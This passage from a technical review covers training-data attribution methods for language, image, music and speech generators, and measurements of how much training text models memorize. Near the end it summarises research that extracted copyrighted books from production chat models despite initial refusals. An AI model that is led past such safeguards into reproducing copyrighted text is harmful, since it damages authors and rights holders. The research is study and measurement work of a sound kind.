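| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |

The test suits unrolling because each repetition replays the same run with the same batches, which is the case unrolling is designed to estimate. It also uses only sixteen small updates, far fewer than a full training run. These correlations are therefore probably higher than they would be for a model trained from scratch.

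The other obstacle is computing time. Four large processors running Liu and colleagues' software could apply K-FAC to 5.9 training passages per second on a model with 110 billion parameters. At that speed, a billion passages would take more than five years.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score, mentioned in the previous section, tests a method on models trained on random subsets of the data. For each subset S, the method predicts the model's output by adding up the estimated effects of the examples in S:

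prediction for S = Σ (estimated effect of z), over every z in S

The score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs, averaged over many queries. It is 1 if the method ranks the models correctly and around 0 if it does no better than chance.

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows that this score can be perfect even when the estimated effects are the wrong size. The four estimated effects are −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 1.5. The six possible halves of the set have means of 1.5, 2, 2.5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5, and the predictions for them, in the same order, are −1.25, −1, −0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1.25. The predictions rank the halves correctly, so the score is 1, although the same estimates understate the effect of removing 10 by a quarter. A payment scheme that divides money in proportion to influence would need the sizes to be right as well as the order.

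### Do the top-ranked examples contain what the model learned?

Neither kind of correlation shows what the top-ranked examples contain. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by controlling what a model could learn. They chose a grammatical pattern or a set of facts, removed the sentences that contained it, and trained two models from the same starting parameters, one on all the text and the other on what was left. If only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it had presumably learned the difference from the removed sentences. A good attribution method should then rank those sentences near the top.

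Their larger model had 356 million parameters and trained on 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They scored a sample of 5 million training sentences against each query. To isolate the pattern, they subtracted each sentence's score for the incorrect version of the query from its score for the correct version. The last three columns show the percentage of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the pattern, counting only queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

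| Pattern | Correct answers, full / filtered model (%) | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1 / 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0 / 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7 / 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0 / 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

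K-FAC did best on all four patterns. BM25, the keyword search from the fact-tracing experiment, found sentences with "himself" and similar words every time, which was easy because those words separated the correct queries from the incorrect ones and the filter had searched for them. BM25 matched K-FAC on the "which" questions and did worse than the best influence method on the other two patterns.

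The facts were statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" whose two names occurred together in at least ten training sentences. The model had to pick the right answer in three different wordings. Filtering lowered its accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1%, and that of a second model, trained on Wikipedia, from 20.5% to 17.3%. This left 52 facts to trace in the first model and 261 in the second. Sentences with both names made up at most 35% of the top ten for the first model and 26% for the second. TrackStar did best, and K-FAC came close. BM25 did worse, but mostly because subtracting the incorrect version of the statement cancelled the name that both versions shared.

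In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think that scaling all gradients to the same length gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

Some of these results are probably too favorable, because they relied on subtracting a matching incorrect version, which someone tracing a real output wouldn't have. Without it, the methods did much worse on "anymore" and "himself", though about as well on the other patterns and on facts. The filters also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences marked as "which" questions had the pattern. Each model was trained only once, so chance differences between runs may also have affected the results.

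A similar weakness with facts has appeared in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues report that when Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

However, a sentence without the pattern can be correctly ranked near the top. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Dai and colleagues tested such indirect evidence on 15 grammatical patterns, using models with 67 million parameters. For each pattern, they used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences, set aside every sentence that contained the pattern, and removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest, about 2.5% of the text. One of those sentences, for a pattern involving words like "themselves", was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves."

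When they retrained without these sentences, accuracy fell more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every pattern and all five sets of starting parameters. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing these sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences chosen by keyword. For the five patterns where they could make the comparison, removing 60,000 sentences that did contain the pattern lowered accuracy less.

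This is strong evidence that influence functions can find useful training data that a keyword search would miss. The experiment used 270 models and about 5,700 processor-hours, and its result applies to groups of 60,000 sentences. Dai and colleagues caution that the scores do not predict how much removal would change the model.

### Disagreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods of scoring documents. The methods fall into four families, which compare gradients, the model's internal states, or numerical summaries of meaning from a separate model, or look for shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models on five tasks each, then used every method to score the same 1,000 documents per model.

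Methods from different families produced largely unrelated rankings. One method's ordering of two documents predicted another's with consistently more than 75% accuracy only when both methods were from the same family, where guessing would be 50% accurate. The only combinations from different families to exceed 65% paired a method based on shared words with one based on summaries of meaning. These patterns were similar across models, so they probably reflect the methods.

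Even within the gradient family, plain gradients and Hessian-adjusted gradients had almost no rank correlation on average, although one predicted the other's choices well. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement on which of two documents matters more, but they fitted the prediction rule separately for each query, and such a rule can also predict well by reversing a ranking. The two methods' rankings may therefore have been similar for some queries and nearly reversed for others.

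Liu and colleagues give an example of such a reversal. They asked which training text had helped a model name Slayer as the band that recorded *South of Heaven*. Gradient comparison gave a paragraph about the album's tempo a score of −82, which would make the paragraph harmful. K-FAC and EK-FAC both gave it positive scores.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim. In a dispute over payment, the parties would need to agree on a method before seeing any scores.

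### Tracing a behavior through an internal concept

Researchers who trace unwanted behavior rarely care about the exact wording of one answer, but the loss depends on every word, so the highest-ranked training examples may have more to do with incidental details than with the behavior. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss with a measure of how strongly a concept is active inside the model.

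When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. Earlier research found directions in these lists that correspond to traits such as "evil" or flattery. If a(x) is the list for text x and v is the direction for a trait, the trait's strength is their product, v · a(x). Concept Influence uses this as the measurement:

score of z = ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The Hessian and the training gradient are the same as before.

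In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The ordinary influence function pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues then tested the rankings by retraining. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or faulty arithmetic. Training on such narrow harmful material can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the "evil" rating that another language model gave the fine-tuned model's answers, and training only on those examples raised it. Concept Influence worked better than the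 ordinary influence function on all four datasets and took almost the same time (1,170 seconds versus 1,161 for 1,000 examples).

A much simpler method, which scores each training example by v · a(z) and uses no gradients, took 57 seconds. It sometimes failed completely on the faulty arithmetic, where the harmful examples don't look evil. But it gave the best results on a real collection of conversations with an assistant. Training on all of them raised the model's capability score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that this method rated safest gave the same capability score and an evil rating of 0.8. The slower method is therefore most useful when the cause of a behavior doesn't resemble the behavior.

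### What a high score supports

Even a correct influence estimate may be a poor guide to the effect of deleting an example. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used EK-FAC to estimate which fine-tuning examples made four language models more or less likely to decline unanswerable questions. They then deleted the selected 2.5% of the data, or doubled its weight, and retrained. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of those predicted. Rewriting the answers in the same examples shifted the models' behavior strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

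Dai and colleagues also removed about 2.5% of their data and saw clear effects. The results may differ because their models learned grammar from scratch, while Luo and colleagues started from models that had already learned a great deal, perhaps including when to decline. The remaining examples may also have taught the same behavior as the deleted ones. In either case, a high score marked an example that could teach the model something different, but did not show that the model needed the example in its original form.

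If K-FAC ranks one narrator's recording first among millions for a generated sentence, then by this approximation the finished synthesizer's loss on that sentence is more sensitive to that recording than to the others. This is a good reason to listen to the recording or test the effect of removing it. But it does not show that the synthesizer would have produced a different sentence without the recording, since the loss can rise slightly while the output stays the same. A score from scaled gradients also can't be converted into a percentage share of the sentence or of a royalty.

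One could test a claim about a larger group as Dai and colleagues did, by removing the thousand highest-ranked recordings, retraining, and comparing the result with that of removing a thousand similar recordings chosen at random. If the sentence changed much more in the first case, that would be good evidence that the thousand recordings together influenced it, though the narrator's recording might still have made no difference.

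## Attribution methods for image, music and speech generators

An influence function requires a number that represents the output. For a language model, the loss on a text works well because it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives that text. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image or a sound over many steps, has no equally convenient number. Its loss measures how well the network predicts noise added to an image, which is only indirectly related to the probability that the model generates that image.

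### Comparing predictions instead of losses

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, explain how the loss can mislead. Let ε be the true noise in one pixel, p the noise predicted by the full model, and q the noise predicted by a model trained without example z. A score based on the loss compares the two errors:

(p − ε)² − (q − ε)²

Suppose the true noise is 0.5, the full model predicts 0.6 and the other model predicts 0.4. Both are wrong by 0.1, so the score is 0, even though removing z changed the prediction. The Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) compares the predictions with each other:

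(p − q)²

Here the squared difference is 0.04. The complete score sums the squared differences over all pixels and averages over many steps and noise samples. To avoid retraining, Lin and colleagues estimate the change in the prediction with a linear approximation, much as an influence function does. Because the difference is squared, the score measures how far removing z would move the prediction, but not whether z made the output more or less likely.

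This also explains why D-TRAK, an earlier method that compares gradients, worked better when its designers replaced the loss with quantities that had no obvious justification, such as the squared size of the predicted noise. Lin and colleagues point out that this quantity leaves out the true noise, which was the source of the trouble. But it reduces a whole prediction to one number. For two pixels, the predictions (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a squared size of 25, so it would not detect a change from one to the other.

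### Influence at different steps

The early steps of generation mostly determine an image's layout and overall colors, and the last ones add fine detail. A training example may therefore affect some steps and not others, so *The Journey, Not the Destination* scores the training examples separately at each step.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, also separate the properties of the output. If a model generates a watercolor of a dog, one training image may have contributed to the dog and another to the style. To isolate the style, they give the network the same noisy image twice, with two descriptions that differ only in style, and subtract one set of internal activations from the other. They repeat this at several steps to record how the model's response to the style develops, then look for training images with similar records.

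In one test, they trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it generate red triangles, which were not in the training data. When they traced the shape, about 92% of the ten highest-ranked training images were triangles, compared with 37% for DAS. This is an advantage if the aim is to separate shape from color. But a program that recognized triangles would have scored 100% without access to the model, so the test is weak evidence about what caused the output.

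### Making the model forget its output

Mirrored unlearning reverses the removal experiment by making the model forget the generated item, then checking which training examples the model performs worse on. This takes one round of forgetting per output, however large the training set is. It can work because the influence-function formula is symmetric in the generated item and the training example, as long as both enter through their losses.

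Suppose training has set the "ah" synthesizer's duration parameter to 120 milliseconds. The synthesizer adds some random variation and produces a vowel of 135 milliseconds, so the squared error is 225. One step to unlearn this vowel raises that error by moving the parameter from 120 to 117 milliseconds.

| Recording | Error before forgetting | Error after forgetting | Change | True change in the error on the generated vowel if the recording is removed |
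|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (100 ms) | 400 | 289 | −111 | −200 |
| Ben (120 ms) | 0 | 9 | +9 | 0 |
| Carla (140 ms) | 400 | 529 | +129 | +400 |

The single forgetting step ranks the recordings correctly, with Carla's first, but does not give the correct size of each one's influence. In a large network even the ranking is uncertain, because forgetting can damage much else that the model has learned.

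Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, present a version developed at Sony AI, called MUCS, that limits this damage. It works as follows:

1. Copy the trained model, then train the copy further on the ordinary training data while raising its loss on the generated image.
2. Stop when that loss reaches 95% of the loss of an untrained network.
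3. Add the same 100 samples of noise to every training image, and compare the losses of the copy and the original.

The score of a training image is the average over those samples of

(loss of copy − loss of original) / (loss of copy + loss of original)

Reusing the same noise for every measurement helped most. With fresh noise each time, the results on one dataset were 19% worse. Dividing by the sum of the losses also helped, but it can produce a wrong ranking. In the table above, it would rank Ben's recording first because the error on his recording was zero before forgetting.

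Serrà and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining. For each of 20 generated images, they removed the 2% of the training set that a method ranked highest, up to 40% in all. They then retrained from scratch and generated the images again from the same random seeds. They did this six times for each method. The test depends on the same seed still giving a very similar image after 40% of the training images are removed at random and the model is retrained. Removing the images that a good method ranks highest should change the output more than random removal does.

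The table gives the chance that an image changed more after targeted removal than after random removal, averaged over four measures of change. A method no better than random would score 0.5. CLIP and DINO are separate networks that represent an image's content as a list of numbers, and a similarity search ranks the training images by how close their lists are to the output's list.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ArtBench-10 (artworks) | COCO (captioned photographs) |
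|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| DINO similarity | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
| AbU, an earlier unlearning method | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |

MUCS clearly beat similarity search on the first two datasets. On COCO, the most varied of the three, similarity search did about as well as the gradient methods and came close to MUCS. Similarity search won on one of the four measures, but that measure uses CLIP and so favors images chosen for their content. Adding similarity scores to those of MUCS raised its result on COCO to 0.801 but lowered it on CIFAR-10 to 0.713. All the images were at most 64 pixels wide, and 2% of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 images, so even the best result does not show that MUCS can identify a single influential image.

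### A similarity search based on denoising

CLIP and DINO know nothing about how diffusion models work. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, derive a similarity measure from the task of removing noise. For a finite training set, the best possible prediction is a weighted average based on all the training images, in which an image at distance d from the noisy one has a weight proportional to

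exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ is the amount of noise. A network that did this perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Earlier theoretical work showed that a network restricted to small patches can instead combine patches from different images into something new. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare patches, and use their weights as attribution scores. Small patches worked best where there was little noise and larger ones where there was more. Above a certain level of noise, the scores contained almost no useful information.

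They tested this with the linear datamodeling score. For generated images of celebrities, patch similarity scored 0.139, CLIP similarity 0.030 and D-TRAK 0.168. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.074, 0.017 and 0.111. They also removed the 1,000 images each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Removing patch similarity's images changed the output's pixels slightly more than removing D-TRAK's.

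A similarity search can thus nearly match a gradient method if it uses the right measure of similarity. But it returns the same results for every model, including one that never trained on the images. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their scores as a principled guess about a model trained on the same data. In a dispute over whether a company used someone's pictures at all, relying on such a guess would mean assuming that it did.

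### Artists and styles as groups

Paying artists requires knowing how much a whole body of work contributed. *GUDA*, also from Sony AI, makes one copy of the model for each group of training images and trains the copy to behave as if that group had been missing. Given a noisy image from the group, the copy learns to respond as if the image had come from similar images in other groups. When the groups are artistic styles, GUDA keeps the content of the prompt and changes the description of the style, for example from energetic and dynamic to grayscale and sketchy. The training also keeps the copy's behavior on everything else close to the original model's.

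A group's score is the drop in the model's estimated log-probability for the generated image. The researchers compared these scores with those from models they had retrained without each group. The first two columns show how often a method and retraining identified the same group as most influential.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of object | 16 artistic styles | Total time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
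| GUDA | 72.7% | 45.6% | 2 hours |
| DAS | 71.6% | not tested | 35 hours |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 33.8% | under a minute |
| AbU | not tested | 4.7% | not tested |
| Guessing | 10% | about 6% | none |

For objects, GUDA's main advantage over DAS is speed. For styles, it was clearly better than CLIP similarity, but its top-ranked style was still wrong for more than half of the images, so a scheme that paid each image's whole royalty to that style would misdirect more than half of the payments. Retraining is an imperfect reference because the researchers started from Stable Diffusion, whose original training set may already have contained the styles, and removed each style only from the additional training. Both scores also measure probability, so agreement between them doesn't show that the picture would have looked different.

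### Unlearning applied to music

*Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025) applies mirrored unlearning to a Sony AI text-to-music model that the researchers trained on 115,000 tracks, or about 4,356 hours. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so they checked the method by making the model forget each of 40 training tracks and seeing whether that track's loss rose the most.

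At first, the forgotten track often did not rank first. Its average rank was about 6,600th, and short tracks ranked especially low. The model fills short tracks up to two minutes with silence, so forgetting one mainly meant forgetting silence. Once the program ignored this silence while forgetting, every forgotten track ranked first. The 100 highest-ranked tracks also resembled the forgotten one more than the 100 lowest-ranked did (0.66 against 0.26 on a measure of audio similarity).

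This is a minimum requirement, since a search for identical files would also rank every track first. The second result supports the method only if similar tracks are the influential ones, and influence methods are supposed to avoid that assumption. Choi and colleagues also scored the training set for 16 newly generated tracks and compared the scores with those of four other methods, but this comparison cannot show which method is right.

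The work nevertheless raised hopes of royalties. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group’s blueprint for AI music detection tech is promising* reported that unlearning can trace the songs behind an output even when they don't sound like it. Complete Music Update (2026) was more careful, saying that the work might help divide up royalties but that the paper demonstrated much less than a headline in the newspaper Nikkei had suggested.

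The caution is justified because the method is an adaptation of AbU, which did little better than chance in MUCS's image tests and no better than chance in GUDA's. AbU's settings are hard to choose, so it may work better on music, but only a retraining test could show that. The amount of computation is another obstacle. Computing the new losses for each generated track took about five hours on eight high-end processors, so a service that generated a thousand tracks a day would need more than 1,600 such processors for attribution alone.

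### Which aspect of the music?

In *ARIA*, Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) use retraining to compare four gradient methods on a small model of piano music stored as notes instead of sound. The best method had a linear datamodeling score of 0.318 and the worst 0.089. Retraining was not feasible for a larger model that generates audio, so they looked for signs that the attribution scores were unreliable. They also measured whether the highest-ranked tracks for each output were alike in rhythm, harmony or timbre (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute).

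One attribution method ranked the tracks almost identically for all 7,148 test items, so the strong similarity in timbre among its highest-ranked tracks had nothing to do with any particular piece. When Han, Panahi and Tatar subtracted the ranking common to all the items, the remaining tracks were less alike than random ones. Their warning signs ranked the four methods for piano music in the same order as retraining did, which is encouraging, though four methods are a small sample.

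Another problem with similarity search was that its results depended on the network used to measure similarity. The main pattern in the rankings of one network, MERT, correlated at about 0.90 with timbre, compared with 0.45 for a network designed to recognize cover versions. A composer with distinctive harmonies and a guitarist with a distinctive tone might therefore prefer different searches.

In a November 2026 study, Han and colleagues split each influence score into three parts:

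score = global part + group part + specific part

The global part is a training segment's average score over all outputs. The group part is its average score over a cluster of outputs, minus the global part. The specific part is what remains of its score for a single output. For example, suppose a segment scores 4 and 2 for the two outputs in one cluster, and −1 and −1 for the two in another. Its global part is 1, the average of all four scores. Its group part for the first cluster is 3 − 1 = 2, and its specific part for the first output is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1.

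They continued training four existing music generators on 30,000 ten-second segments and scored the segments in nine ways. The global part accounted for between 1.4% and 65% of the variation in the scores, depending on the model and method. Scaling all gradients to the same length, a common remedy, hardly reduced this share. To check that the parts were real, they removed the 3,000 segments that ranked highest on one part and retrained. For all three parts and in all four models, this made the outputs in question less probable than removing segments at random did. The effects were small, however, as losing a tenth of the additional training data lowered the average probability of each audio code by roughly 2% at most.

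The clusters of outputs that depended on the same segments did not match musical categories well. Two outputs in the same cluster shared a genre 9% to 20% of the time, compared with about 8% by chance. Han and colleagues conclude that the clusters are unrelated to genre, though "weakly related" would be fairer because every figure is above chance. Even so, a genre label is a poor substitute for an influence score.

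Their result also complicates paying musicians. The global part seems to suit a general fee for training better than a royalty on one song. The specific part looks like a better basis for royalties, but it depends on how the outputs are grouped. When Han and colleagues grouped them by genre instead, between 20% and 57% of the 50 highest-ranked segments changed. Two payment schemes that grouped outputs differently could therefore pay quite different musicians, even if they used the same influence scores.

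### What exists for speech

No published study appears to test training-data attribution on a text-to-speech system by removing recordings and retraining. In related work, *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* identifies synthesizers from their output but merges those that differ only in their training data, so two systems trained on different people can count as one source. *Open-Set Source Tracing as Compositional Factors via Structured Prototypes* (2026) treats training data as part of a synthesizer's identity, along with its design. This might help show that two systems learned from the same collection, but not which recordings in it mattered.

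*Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* audited synthetic speech but produced no influence scores. It could not even establish exactly which software had made each clip, because the records had no version stamp for each clip and used model names that can refer to different versions over time.

The closest experiment to attribution for speech generators is in *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data* (2025), which trains synthesizers on artificial collections that differ in sentence variety, number of speakers, noise or speaking style. Such a comparison can show, for instance, that a synthesizer needs varied sentences, but it cannot identify whose sentences the synthesizer used. In the style comparison, each style came from a different synthesizer, so an apparent effect of read-aloud speech, for example, could instead come from the system that generated it.

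It should be possible to adapt the existing methods to speech synthesizers. Some, such as Qwen3-TTS, generate one code after another, like the music models that Han and colleagues studied, so their loss is tied directly to the probability of the output. DAS or MUCS could be applied to those that produce speech by gradually removing noise.

### Words, voice, prosody and room

A single score would be hard to interpret for speech, because a training recording can affect the output's pronunciation, voice, prosody (rhythm, stress and intonation) or apparent recording conditions. For example, a synthesizer might learn to pronounce "Siobhan" from a narrator whose recordings don't affect the voice it uses. Each property would need its own measurement. A speech recognizer could check the words, a speaker encoder the voice, and ordinary signal analysis the pitch, timing, noise and echo. One could then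 estimate how removing a recording changes each property, as Zhang and colleagues do for shape and color.

Voice-cloning systems complicate attribution in a way that most image generators don't, because much of the output comes from the reference clip. *Dynamic Prosody Prediction in LLM-based TTS for Improving Speaker Similarity* (2026) describes a system that receives the clip as codes for its sound, separate codes for its prosody and a numerical description of the speaker. In one of the paper's tests, the clip came from the same speaker as the target sentence and expressed the same emotion. If the output has the right intonation in such a test, that intonation may come more from the clip than from the roughly 50,000 hours of training speech.

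To separate the two, one would have to vary both. Suppose a narrator's recordings are in the training set, and a speaker encoder measures how much the output sounds like her. These figures are invented:

| | Her clip | Someone else's clip |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with her recordings | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Trained without them | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Changing the clip lowers the similarity by 0.37 or 0.38, while removing her recordings from training lowers it by 0.02 or 0.03. For the pronunciation of "Siobhan", training might have a large effect and the clip almost none.

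Without this kind of control, mirrored unlearning could give the wrong result. If the synthesizer is made to unlearn a sentence spoken in the narrator's voice, it may also get worse at her training recordings, because they sound like the sentence. Her recordings would then rank highly even if the voice had come entirely from the clip. One remedy would be to generate the same sentence with several different clips and score the training set for each version. Recordings that rank highly every time would be more likely to have influenced the words, but confirming this would still require retraining without them.

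## Finding copied training data in model outputs

Sometimes a neural model reproduces a training example so closely that one can identify the source of the output, almost as in unit selection. Such copies are exceptions to attribution decay, which describes typical outputs.

A model has memorized an example if it stores the example closely enough for someone to reproduce or detect it. Extraction means getting the model to output the example, and a model can memorize examples that nobody manages to extract.

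### Continuing a known passage

Researchers usually test for copying by giving a language model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the other 50 (about 38 words). *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes this as the common set-up. The test grew out of work by Carlini and colleagues, who in 2021 recovered hundreds of passages word for word from a language model.

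In the simplest form of the test, the model always picks the most probable next token, so the result is yes or no. This can miss a passage that users would often see. For example, a model might be almost certain of every correct token except one, to which it gives a probability of 45%, while giving a wrong token 55%. The test would never find the passage, but a model that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, as most do in use, would produce it in nearly 45% of attempts.

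*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore asks how likely a copy is to appear at least once in n attempts. If p is the probability of a copy in one attempt, the answer is

chance of at least one copy = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A program can calculate p, the probability that the model reproduces a 50-token passage in one attempt, without generating any outputs. It feeds the true passage through the model, records the probability of each correct token and multiplies the 50 probabilities. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would reproduce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time.

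A version of Meta's Llama 1 with about 30 billion parameters had a 35.2% chance of copying one passage from *The Great Gatsby* in a single attempt, which corresponds to roughly 98% per token. The chance of at least one copy is 73% after three attempts and 95% after seven. If the chance per attempt were 0.1%, the chance after seven attempts would be only 0.7%, and reaching 95% would take 2,995 attempts. Whether a passage counts as extractable thus depends on how many attempts one allows and how sure of success one wants to be.

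### Telling copying from prediction

A match with a training recording is weak evidence of copying on its own. The "ah" synthesizer's output matches Ben's recording perfectly, but it matches Dev, who was not recorded, equally well. Someone who tested it only on Ben's recording would miss this and report a perfect copy.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, apply the same check to language models. They run the test on training passages and also on similar passages that the model can't have seen. Suppose there are N of these control passages. The evidence that the model memorized a candidate passage is

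p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

With 99 controls, a candidate that beats all of them gets 1/100, and one that ties with or loses to four gets 5/100. If the controls resemble the candidate, someone who accepts only values of 0.01 or less will wrongly accept an unseen passage at most 1% of the time.

One test of OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training set, used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries it had trained on and 5,000 control passages from entries dated after its training ended. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate estimated from the controls was 1.84%, about a quarter as high. At 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and a single control, which turned out to have been in the training data. Short matches are therefore poor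 evidence of copying, while exact matches of 50 tokens are good evidence.

Comparing training and non-training passages also reveals when a test's prompt gives the model the text it is supposed to recall. When Cooper and colleagues gave a chat version of the model a passage and asked for it to be repeated, the model repeated training and non-training passages equally often.

Membership inference, which tests whether an example was in the training set, can't replace this comparison when the suspected copy is an output. Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2024) found in *Tracing the Roots* that simple tests of this kind mistake an image generator's own pictures for training images, because the generator's loss is even lower on its own pictures than on the training images.

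### Whole books from language models

Average rates of copying hide large differences between works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. It took 100-token passages from each book, starting a new one every ten characters, and measured how much of the book fell within the endings of passages that the model would complete word for word with a given probability.

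Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, and most of the 200 books tested showed less than 2% coverage. But it could reproduce 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in passages that each had at least a 1% probability of being generated, and 43% in passages that each had at least a 50% probability. At the 1% threshold, coverage was 0.38% for *Sandman Slim*, by one of the authors who sued Meta. Pythia 12B, a smaller model also trained on Books3, reached only 0.40% for *Harry Potter*.

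These tests supply the true text before every piece, so they don't show whether the model would produce the whole book in one go. Cooper and colleagues tested that separately with Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had a program search for the most probable continuation, adding only chapter headings. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 out of 1 in a word-by-word comparison.

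Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish text a model has memorized from text it would ever produce in practice. They paired each of four books in the training set with a later book by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. After removing quotations from older works, they used the score of the highest-scoring passage in the later book as the cutoff for the earlier one. These cutoffs were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

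A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ. The larger figures are less reliable than those for Wikipedia, because each cutoff comes from a single control book and its error rate is unknown.

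Commercial models are harder to test, since outsiders can't see their token probabilities and the companies try to prevent copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, nevertheless recovered long passages from four such models in August and September 2025. They counted only passages with at least 100 matching words, in the same order as in the book and with small gaps allowed. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

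| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a direct request, while the other two at first refused. Each figure comes from one run, with settings that differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank the models by how much they copy. *Harry Potter* was also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven copyrighted books and two older ones, and most attempts recovered 10% or less, but they recovered more than 94% of four books, including *1984*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their control was a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of the models continued even its opening.

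### Copies that nobody asked for

A user who hasn't read the training set won't normally type the opening of one of its documents. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured copying with and without such openings in the prompt, checking 200,000 outputs from three models against their full public training sets. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, from the lowest to the highest result.

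| What the model received | Outputs with a long copied passage |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence close to the training topics | 1.4–2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

Most of the text copied by the models that received nothing was licenses, code, templates and similar boilerplate, so their high figure is less alarming than it looks. All three were base models, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant, so the rates may not apply to chatbots.

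When given a document's opening, the model produced that document's true continuation only 1.0% to 2.2% of the time. Most of the long copies came from other documents. The usual test would have counted these as failures, but checking the whole training set found them.

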